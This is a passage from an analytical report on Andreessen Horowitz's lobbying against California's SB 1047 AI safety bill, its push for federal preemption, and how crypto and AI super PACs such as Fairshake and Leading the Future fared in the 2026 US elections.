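Ron Conway, who founded the investment firm SV Angel, is a Democratic donor who supported Kamala Harris in 2024. In August of that year, he broke with Fairshake over its campaign against Brown, whose seat the Democrats needed to hold the Senate. Fourteen months later, he gave $500,000 to Think Big. Apart from the Brockmans and Perplexity, the other founding donor was Lonsdale, whose company gave $250,000 to American Mission, according to NOTUS.

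Conway objects to Fairshake's one-issue rule. A fund that judges candidates only on crypto will oppose a senator who is hostile to it, even if the senator's defeat gives the other party control of the Senate.

Spending in the 2026 cycle was lopsided in both networks:

| | Supporting Republicans | Supporting Democrats | Opposing Democrats | Opposing Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | $74.8 million | $30.5 million | $35.7 million | $0 |
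| Leading the Future | $18.8 million | $10.6 million | $8.2 million | $0 |

These figures, from Citation Needed, suggest that party matters to both networks, though they do not prove that either is secretly partisan. Neither network spent anything against Republican critics, although there were some, at least on AI, where members of both parties had opposed a ten-year ban on state rules in 2025. But Republicans have been friendlier to crypto, so a one-issue fund would also favor them, and supporting one Republican in a primary hurts that candidate's Republican rivals.

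By October 2026 Conway had changed his mind again. Jay Carney, who works for him, told Politico that Conway regretted ever giving to Leading the Future. Hashim and Irwin think the group repeated Fairshake's mistake of courting donors from both parties and then alienating some of them with partisan moves.

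## How did the firm argue against SB 1047, and was it the same case it made for crypto?

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take safety precautions. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, and the state Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1. Andreessen Horowitz began its public campaign against the bill in June, a month before its founders published the Little Tech Agenda.

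### What the bill required

The main duties applied to anyone who trained a "covered model". A model qualified if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and computing power worth over $100 million at market prices. A developer could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The main threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model of the time, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

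Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The developer also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and submit to outside audits.

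In *California's Senate Bill 1047*, an episode of the firm's podcast, Midha and Harris (2024) called the bill "the tip of the iceberg", with more than 600 other AI bills pending around the country. Anjney Midha, then a general partner at the firm, warned in a follow-up, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), that developers would be liable for what other people did with their models.

Wiener replied on 1 July to the firm and to Y Combinator, a startup investor that also opposed the bill. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) accused both of spreading falsehoods among founders and asked them for detailed amendments. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered on 2 August with a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy.

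### Did it apply to startups?

Wiener wrote that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups". Ramaswamy disagreed, claiming that "even early-stage AI startups have training costs that routinely exceed this threshold". He cited many AI startups, including several in the firm's portfolio, that had raised well over $100 million to pay for training.

This does not show that the bill would have covered them. A startup may spread that money over several models and several years, while the bill counted only spending on computing power for a single model. That model also had to pass the 10^26 test, and according to Wiener, no publicly released model had done so. Ramaswamy counted three models above 3 × 10^25 operations, none from an early-stage startup: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. The bill applied this lower figure only to the fine-tuning of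 a model it already covered, so the figure did not make any of the three subject to the bill.

If Ramaswamy's claim about early-stage startups were true, it would also weaken the firm's case for sparing them. That case rests on startups being short of staff and money, and a company that can spend $100 million on computing power for one model is in a different position. Ramaswamy argued that large companies have "armies of lawyers", while even well-funded AI startups spend most of their money on computing and have little left for legal advice. His evidence was a news story about OpenAI, which few people would consider a small company and which was on course to lose as much as $5 billion that year.

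Ramaswamy had a stronger argument when he predicted that the rules would reach more companies over time. He noted that the computing power used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year, and compared the bill to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" that would now cover a smartphone. That is a fair criticism of a rule based on computing power alone, but SB 1047 covered a new model only if it also cost over $100 million, a figure legislators had indexed to inflation. As computing became cheaper, a training run of 10^26 operations would eventually cost less than that, and the bill would no longer cover it.

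Fine-tuning was the exception because the bill set no minimum cost for it, as Ramaswamy pointed out, so falling prices could eventually have brought in smaller companies. But he also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The June text defined a developer as someone who did the original training or fine-tuned a model with enough computing power to pass a set threshold, and the final text kept this approach, so a startup that made small changes to Meta's model would have had no duties as a developer.

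Startups could still have suffered indirectly. If a court ordered a developer to shut down a model, every business that relied on it could lose access, as Ramaswamy noted. A large developer might also have stopped giving its models away. These arguments are better than the claim that the bill covered startups directly. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) likewise concluded that the requirements were less likely to affect startups, "at least in the near term".

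### Could founders go to prison?

The bill required a senior officer of the developer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Andreessen Horowitz was more careful in its Q&A with Midha, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, warning that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new regulator "could land a developer in jail for perjury".

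Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a mistaken prediction is not perjury. Ramaswamy largely accepted this but objected that officers had to describe the "nature and magnitude" of harms a model might cause, and the risk that their precautions would fail. Nobody can know these things precisely. He expected lawyers to protect their clients by listing every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less useful.

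Wiener had the stronger legal argument, since an officer who honestly left out an unlikely disaster would not have lied. But the firm was right that the bill contained a criminal penalty. Ramaswamy's practical point was also good, because a founder may reasonably dislike signing a forecast under threat of prosecution even if a conviction is very unlikely.

### New liability and the size of the penalties

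Wiener argued that the bill added little liability, because people harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer. Under SB 1047, he wrote, only the state attorney general could sue, and only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed.

That description understated the reach of his own bill. Under the June text, the attorney general could seek some remedies for an imminent threat to public safety, before any catastrophe occurred. Legislators limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk only in August. The duties to write a protocol and hire auditors were also new, so Ramaswamy was right that the bill created new liability.

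He was less convincing when he argued that, under existing law, contracts between developers and users usually prevent negligence claims for "pure economic loss". The bill was about deaths and large-scale destruction, and most victims of a cyberattack on a power grid would have no contract with the developer.

Ramaswamy called the penalties "massive". The bill capped them at 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for each later one. For a $100 million training run, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for the second. The attorney general could also seek damages. A company that had spent nearly all its money on the run might struggle to pay even the first penalty. But $10 million is only 2% of the $500 million in damage that made a cyberattack a critical harm, so the penalty alone might not have deterred a rich developer.

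### The shutdown duty and open-source models

Anyone can download and change an open-source AI model. Developers of these models worried about the bill's requirement that they be able to shut a model down, because they cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener wrote that the requirement applied only to models a developer controlled. Ramaswamy replied that the bill's text set that limit for derivatives of a covered model but not for the covered model itself.

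He had found a flaw in the drafting. The June definition of a full shutdown listed "a covered model" without mentioning control. But it also classed every unmodified copy as a derivative, so a downloaded copy would have been exempt. Wiener had therefore described the practical effect correctly, though the text was needlessly confusing.

Ramaswamy also compared "kill switches" to backdoors in encryption, which hackers can exploit. The Assembly committee had amended the bill so that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that ran a model rather than the model itself. For a company running its own model, that could mean turning off its servers.

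The more serious problem for open source was that a developer had to guard against critical harms from copies that other people had fine-tuned using fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations. The committee's analysts doubted that this was possible. They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and OpenAI's guidance that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after about 200,000 tokens. On those figures, a user could alter a model with about one 65-millionth as much data as it was trained on. A developer that sells access through its own servers can watch for dangerous changes and withdraw the model, but one that has published the model cannot.

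Midha had raised downstream liability in June. Ramaswamy's letter gave more space to an advisory committee on open-source AI, whose guidelines he feared would become extra rules. The analysts' objection was stronger.

### Regulating use instead of development

Like Horowitz before him, Ramaswamy opposed regulating AI research. He argued that rules should begin when companies offer a product to the public, and that existing law already banned biological weapons and large cyberattacks. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a letter to readers of the education site DeepLearning.AI, made a similar case from outside the firm. The letter called for lawmakers to ban specific abuses, such as nonconsensual deepfake pornography, and to fund safety research.

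This approach suits harms that are limited and easy to trace. A bank that uses AI to discriminate against borrowers can pay compensation and change its system. The approach works less well for the harms in SB 1047, because prosecuting someone after a biological attack does not undo it, and the attacker may have no money to compensate anyone. Some dangers also arise before a model is released, for instance if a thief copies it from the developer's computers. The firm's argument therefore depends heavily on how likely such disasters are. Ramaswamy called the bill's benefits to California "essentially nil" but did not estimate the risk.

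He also did not provide the detailed alternative Wiener had requested. He wrote that any regulation should focus on "minimizing the risk of negative outcomes", which was Wiener's stated aim too.

### The August amendments and the veto

Wiener amended the bill again two weeks after the firm's letter. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, listed the main changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Others appear in the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Together they met many of Ramaswamy's specific objections:

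| Objection in the firm's letter | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Officers face prosecution for perjury | No perjury clause |
| Fine-tuning has no minimum cost | Fine-tuning counts only above $10 million |
| "Reasonable assurance" is vague | Developers must take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law |
| A new Frontier Model Division has too much power | An existing state agency takes over its main duties |
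| The shutdown duty covers models outside the developer's control | The duty covers only models the developer controls |
| Rivals can get confidential reports through public records requests | Safety protocols and audit reports are exempt from such requests |

Other groups had also lobbied for changes, so the firm was not solely responsible for them. The final bill still regulated development, required annual audits from 2026 and made developers take reasonable care over modified copies of their models. Anthropic, which would probably have had to comply, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now likely outweighed its harms, according to Fortune's *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (2024).

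The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, according to FastDemocracy, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He differed from the firm on a central point. Ramaswamy had complained that the bill would reach small companies, whereas Newsom objected that it covered only the largest models. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), he wrote that this might give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He and the firm agreed that size was a poor measure of risk, but a law that addressed his objection could have regulated more startups.

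### How the crypto and AI cases compare

The firm made several of the same arguments about crypto and AI. In the agenda, it complained about agencies hostile to crypto. Ramaswamy made a similar complaint about the proposed Frontier Model Division, which he said would have "unchecked discretion" over who had to comply. However, the bill's June text required the division to follow scientific evidence and accepted standards, and did not let it change the $100 million threshold.

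The SB 1047 letter turned the agenda's argument about American power into a specific warning about China. Ramaswamy wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that burdens on American developers could drive them to other states or countries. Competition from China is a reason for California to keep the costs of regulation low, but it does not show whether a particular safety test is worth its cost.

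The theory that incumbents use regulation against startups fits SB 1047 poorly. Ramaswamy argued that the bill's paperwork would help "big tech", but he also wrote that "nearly every major developer and investor" in AI had raised concerns about it. If the bill had protected the largest developers, more of them should have welcomed it. Those developers may have disliked the cost even though it would have hurt smaller rivals more, but his letter gives no evidence of that. Startups also seem to have had allies in Sacramento, since the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill.

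The two cases differ most in what the firm wanted from lawmakers. Crypto companies were already facing investigations and lawsuits under older financial laws, and Horowitz asked for new federal rules that would clarify how to comply. On AI, the firm first fought a state bill that had not taken effect and argued that existing law was enough. A cynic would say the firm supports whichever laws hurt its investments least.

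More charitably, the firm's positions on crypto and AI can be read as consistent. Crypto exchanges handle customers' money, so rules for exchanges regulate the use of a technology, which is what the firm recommends for AI too. But the two cases differ in who bears the risk. When a crypto company fails, the losses fall mainly on people who chose to deal with it. SB 1047 was meant to prevent disasters whose victims might never have used the model, and clear rules for customers would not protect them.

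### From a state bill to a national standard

The firm's AI position grew into a campaign for federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Early signs of this appeared in 2024, when Midha and Harris warned of 600 bills and Ramaswamy argued that SB 1047 violated the Constitution by burdening interstate commerce. Ramaswamy also claimed that developers could escape the bill by leaving California. This is in tension with his constitutional argument, since a law that companies can avoid by moving burdens the rest of the country less. Wiener insisted that leaving would not exempt them, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state.

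In 2025 the firm supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. It argued mainly that a "patchwork" of state rules would be hardest on startups. Perault's point about complicated rules applies more strongly to fifty laws than to one. This is a good argument for a single set of rules, but the moratorium would have blocked state laws without creating a federal law to replace them. On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from President Trump's budget bill, as *AI Legislative Update* (2025) reported. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, sponsored the amendment to remove it.

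After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, and Wiener drew on its work for a successor bill, SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The state Senate approved the bill 37–0, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) confirms that it became law. SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This protects startups more directly than SB 1047 did, because a young company can raise and spend heavily on training before it has much revenue.

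In December 2025 the firm called for a federal law that would have Congress govern how companies develop AI models, let states police harmful uses within their borders, and set a national transparency standard for developers. Ramaswamy's letter had offered no such plan. Also in December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so lasting preemption depends on Congress or the courts.

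Leading the Future also wants a single national standard, which could displace both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the AI safety law that Alex Bores sponsored. Supporters of state laws reply that states are filling a gap left by Congress, and that overriding them before Congress acts would leave developers with few binding safety duties. The firm can fairly answer that California's rules affect companies and customers across the country, but only Californians elect the people who write them. That is a reason for Congress to pass its own law. The law's requirements would determine whether it protected startups or mainly relieved the largest developers, and it could be as strict as SB 1047.

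## What did the spending achieve in the 2026 elections?

Leading the Future's biggest fight of 2026 was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where it opposed Alex Bores, the state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Barrientos, in *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms*, describes the act as requiring AI companies to disclose safety incidents, a duty that SB 1047 would also have created in California. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Public First, a rival network with backing from the AI developer Anthropic, spent about $15 million to support him. In total, outside groups spent over $40 million on the race, the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Bores lost to Micah Lasher.

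Bores's defeat is weak evidence that the attack worked, because the nomination went to another supporter of the law that had made him a target. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Public First also outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. Other groups spent the remaining $17 million or so, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of one network's advertisements.

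The attack may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). But his rise doesn't prove that the attack backfired, because little-known candidates often rise in the polls once voters have heard of them, and $15 million of supportive spending would help most candidates.

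Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. When Axios asked about it, Josh Vlasto said the group would continue backing candidates who support a national AI framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that the group knew it was not responsible for the defeat. Boasting would also have been awkward because the winner had sponsored the same law.

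The network did better in some lower-profile primaries. In Texas, its Republican arm, American Mission, spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, who won the Republican nomination for a House seat (Texas Tribune, 2026). The advertisement called Gober a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI.

### The November results

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026).

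AI money played a small part in the close races. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that super PACs on both sides of the AI debate spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. Leading the Future and Public First had spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Five days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

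Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its network had reported $34 million in cash, so it could have spent far more. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despises data centre construction. That hostility may explain the caution, but a network that wants allies in Congress also has a reason to prefer candidates who are sure to win.

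The large exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where the Republican Darline Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews by 46.7% to 51.1%. Sataua reports that American Mission and Building the Future spent $4.8 million on Graham during the cycle, more than the AI industry spent on any other competitive general election race. Hashim and Irwin identify Building the Future as Leading the Future's own super PAC, so all of the money came from one network. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) gives a lower figure of nearly $4.1 million for the primary runoff and the general election. White does not say which committees paid, so that figure may leave one out or miss some late spending.

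Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, calls South Carolina the only competitive race that Leading the Future played in. That is true of the large sums, but Sataua's list of the closest races includes three others in which the network had spent money at some point in the cycle:

| Race | Candidate the network supported | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost |
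| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won |

Public First had mixed results in the election, which it called "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It spent about $857,000 supporting Moskowitz's opponent, who lost, and $960,000 in an Alabama primary on a Republican who then lost in November. It also spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican incumbent in Colorado, who lost his seat.

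The national swing explains most of these results better than AI does. James Blair, who ran Donald Trump's midterm strategy, wrote that tactics had "little to no bearing" on the outcome (Sanders, 2026, *Trump's midterm strategist outlines what Republicans need to change*). Blair has an interest in saying so, but the size of the Democratic victory supports him. A super PAC that backed Republicans in close races was likely to lose, no matter which industry funded it. Hashim, a critic of Leading the Future, also thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local contests.

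In those local contests, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The network's support gave Andrews a line of attack against her opponent, whom she called "Data Center Darline", though nobody knows how many votes it changed. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed AI guardrails. The ballot measures are weak evidence for this, because people can object to a data centre near their homes without having any view on safety tests for AI models.

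Leading the Future's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, told Axios in the summer that its resources would go towards "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". That aim makes safe seats look more useful, because their members vote on AI bills like anyone else and tend to stay in Congress for a long time. But most of them would have won without the network's help, so it can hope for their goodwill but can't claim credit for their election.

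### How Fairshake reached a 92% win rate

A Fairshake spokesman told the newsletter Crypto In America that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White's total of 84 wins in 92 races differs slightly from Fairshake's count. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to the losing side.

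A super PAC can raise its win rate cheaply by backing candidates who are certain to win. Suppose it wins 10 of 18 competitive races, or 56%, and also spends $150,000 on each of 26 sure winners. For $3.9 million, its record rises to 36 wins in 44 races, or 82%, without changing any result. With 74 sure winners instead of 26, its rate would reach 91%. The sums are realistic, since White's election guide lists 26 seats that each drew about $150,000 from crypto super PACs.

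According to the same guide, crypto and AI super PACs spent money in 171 contests. The 105 safe bets made up 61% of these contests but received 18% of the money, while the 44 competitive contests received 72%. White counts a general election as competitive if the Cook Political Report rates it a toss-up or leaning to one side, and a primary if the polls are close.

A quarter of all the money went to Ohio. Crypto groups spent more than $40 million there to support Jon Husted, a Republican senator, and another $24 million to oppose Sherrod Brown, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*. Brown won and returned to the Senate, which casts doubt on Fairshake's claim to have removed him in 2024. The industry spent $40.1 million in Ohio that year, then spent 60% more in 2026 and got the opposite result. The opponents were different, and the money may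 have narrowed Brown's margin, but the national mood fits both outcomes better than the spending does.

Fairshake lost two other competitive general elections. In one of them, Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, an industry ally who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost his seat. Fairshake won the fourth, in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against the independent Dan Osborn and helped keep a Republican ally on the Senate Banking Committee.

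Crypto money had a better record in primaries. The industry's super PACs spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, of which $30.8 million backed winners. Advertising plausibly matters more in these races because voters cannot choose by party. But Juliana Stratton won the Democratic Senate primary in Illinois by nearly eight points even though Fairshake spent about $10 million against her.

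### Do lawmakers fear the money?

Campaign money can also influence lawmakers before any vote, if they avoid a position because they expect to be attacked for it. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White described this as a main purpose of the AI super PACs. She said that one junior member such as Bores would have had little influence on AI law, but that his race could send a message to other candidates. Brian Armstrong, who runs Coinbase, openly made a similar threat about crypto in 2024, when he said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

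Crypto legislation offers some evidence that this works. In 2025, after Fairshake's first big campaign, Congress passed the Genius Act, which sets rules for stablecoins, crypto tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar. Some Democrats voted for it and for the Clarity Act, which sets broader rules for digital assets. In 2026 crypto groups spent about $1 million each on three of these Democrats, Janelle Bynum, Steven Horsford and Derek Tran, in general elections they were likely to win. Other Democrats could see that voting for crypto bills might bring similar support, and that opposing them might bring the kind of spending Brown had faced.

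But rewarding members of Congress after a vote does not show that they voted that way to get the reward. Republicans controlled Congress in 2025 and were already friendlier to crypto, so much of the industry's programme had support that Fairshake did not need to win with money or threats. The Senate then blocked the Clarity Act in September 2026, less than two months before the election. Crypto groups had raised roughly $260 million by the end of the campaign, so fear of their spending should have been near its peak when the Senate acted. Senators may have had other reasons to block the bill, but the threat of that spending was not enough to get it through.

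The evidence from AI is even weaker. Congress has not passed the single national standard that Leading the Future wants. The network started at a disadvantage, because the Senate had voted 99–1 against a ban on state AI laws about eight weeks before it launched.

Politicians who challenge the AI industry can also expect the kind of help Bores received. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the nonprofit behind Public First raised $20 million in ten days around the New York primary, which its organisers credited to a backlash against the attacks on candidates who favour regulation. Not all of the $80 million can go to campaigns, since Anthropic barred the use of its $20 million gift for elections. Still, Fairshake has faced no rival network of this size, and a threat to spend against a candidate is less effective when the candidate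 can expect supporters to spend more than the attacker. Andreessen Horowitz could fairly point out that part of this help comes from a leading AI developer, and that the agenda warned about large companies that welcome rules.

Some politicians have treated the industry's hostility as an advantage. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He then campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his state Senate primary in June. In November, Brown told his supporters, "I do not work for data centers," and Andrews attacked "billionaires or data center companies" in her victory speech (Hendrix 2026, *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*). These examples are all winners, though, and a legislator who quietly dropped an AI bill to avoid an attack would not mention it in a speech, so deterrence could be more common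 than it looks.

Hashim thinks members of Congress will fear the industry's super PACs less than before. He expects Congress to pass a strong AI law in early 2027, with mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models. The law would be tougher than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, and would override fewer state laws. He estimates that Democrats could hold 56 Senate seats. They would then need four Republican votes and the president's signature. If such a bill fails, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was fear of the super PACs or ordinary Republican opposition.

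### Since the election

Citation Needed's tallies show no repeat of the donation the firm made to Fairshake just after the 2024 election, although a very recent one would not yet appear in FEC filings. The firm and its founders do not appear to have commented publicly on the results.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million, according to Stan. Crypto super PACs had spent about $170 million of their $260 million, which would leave them up to $90 million for the next campaign.
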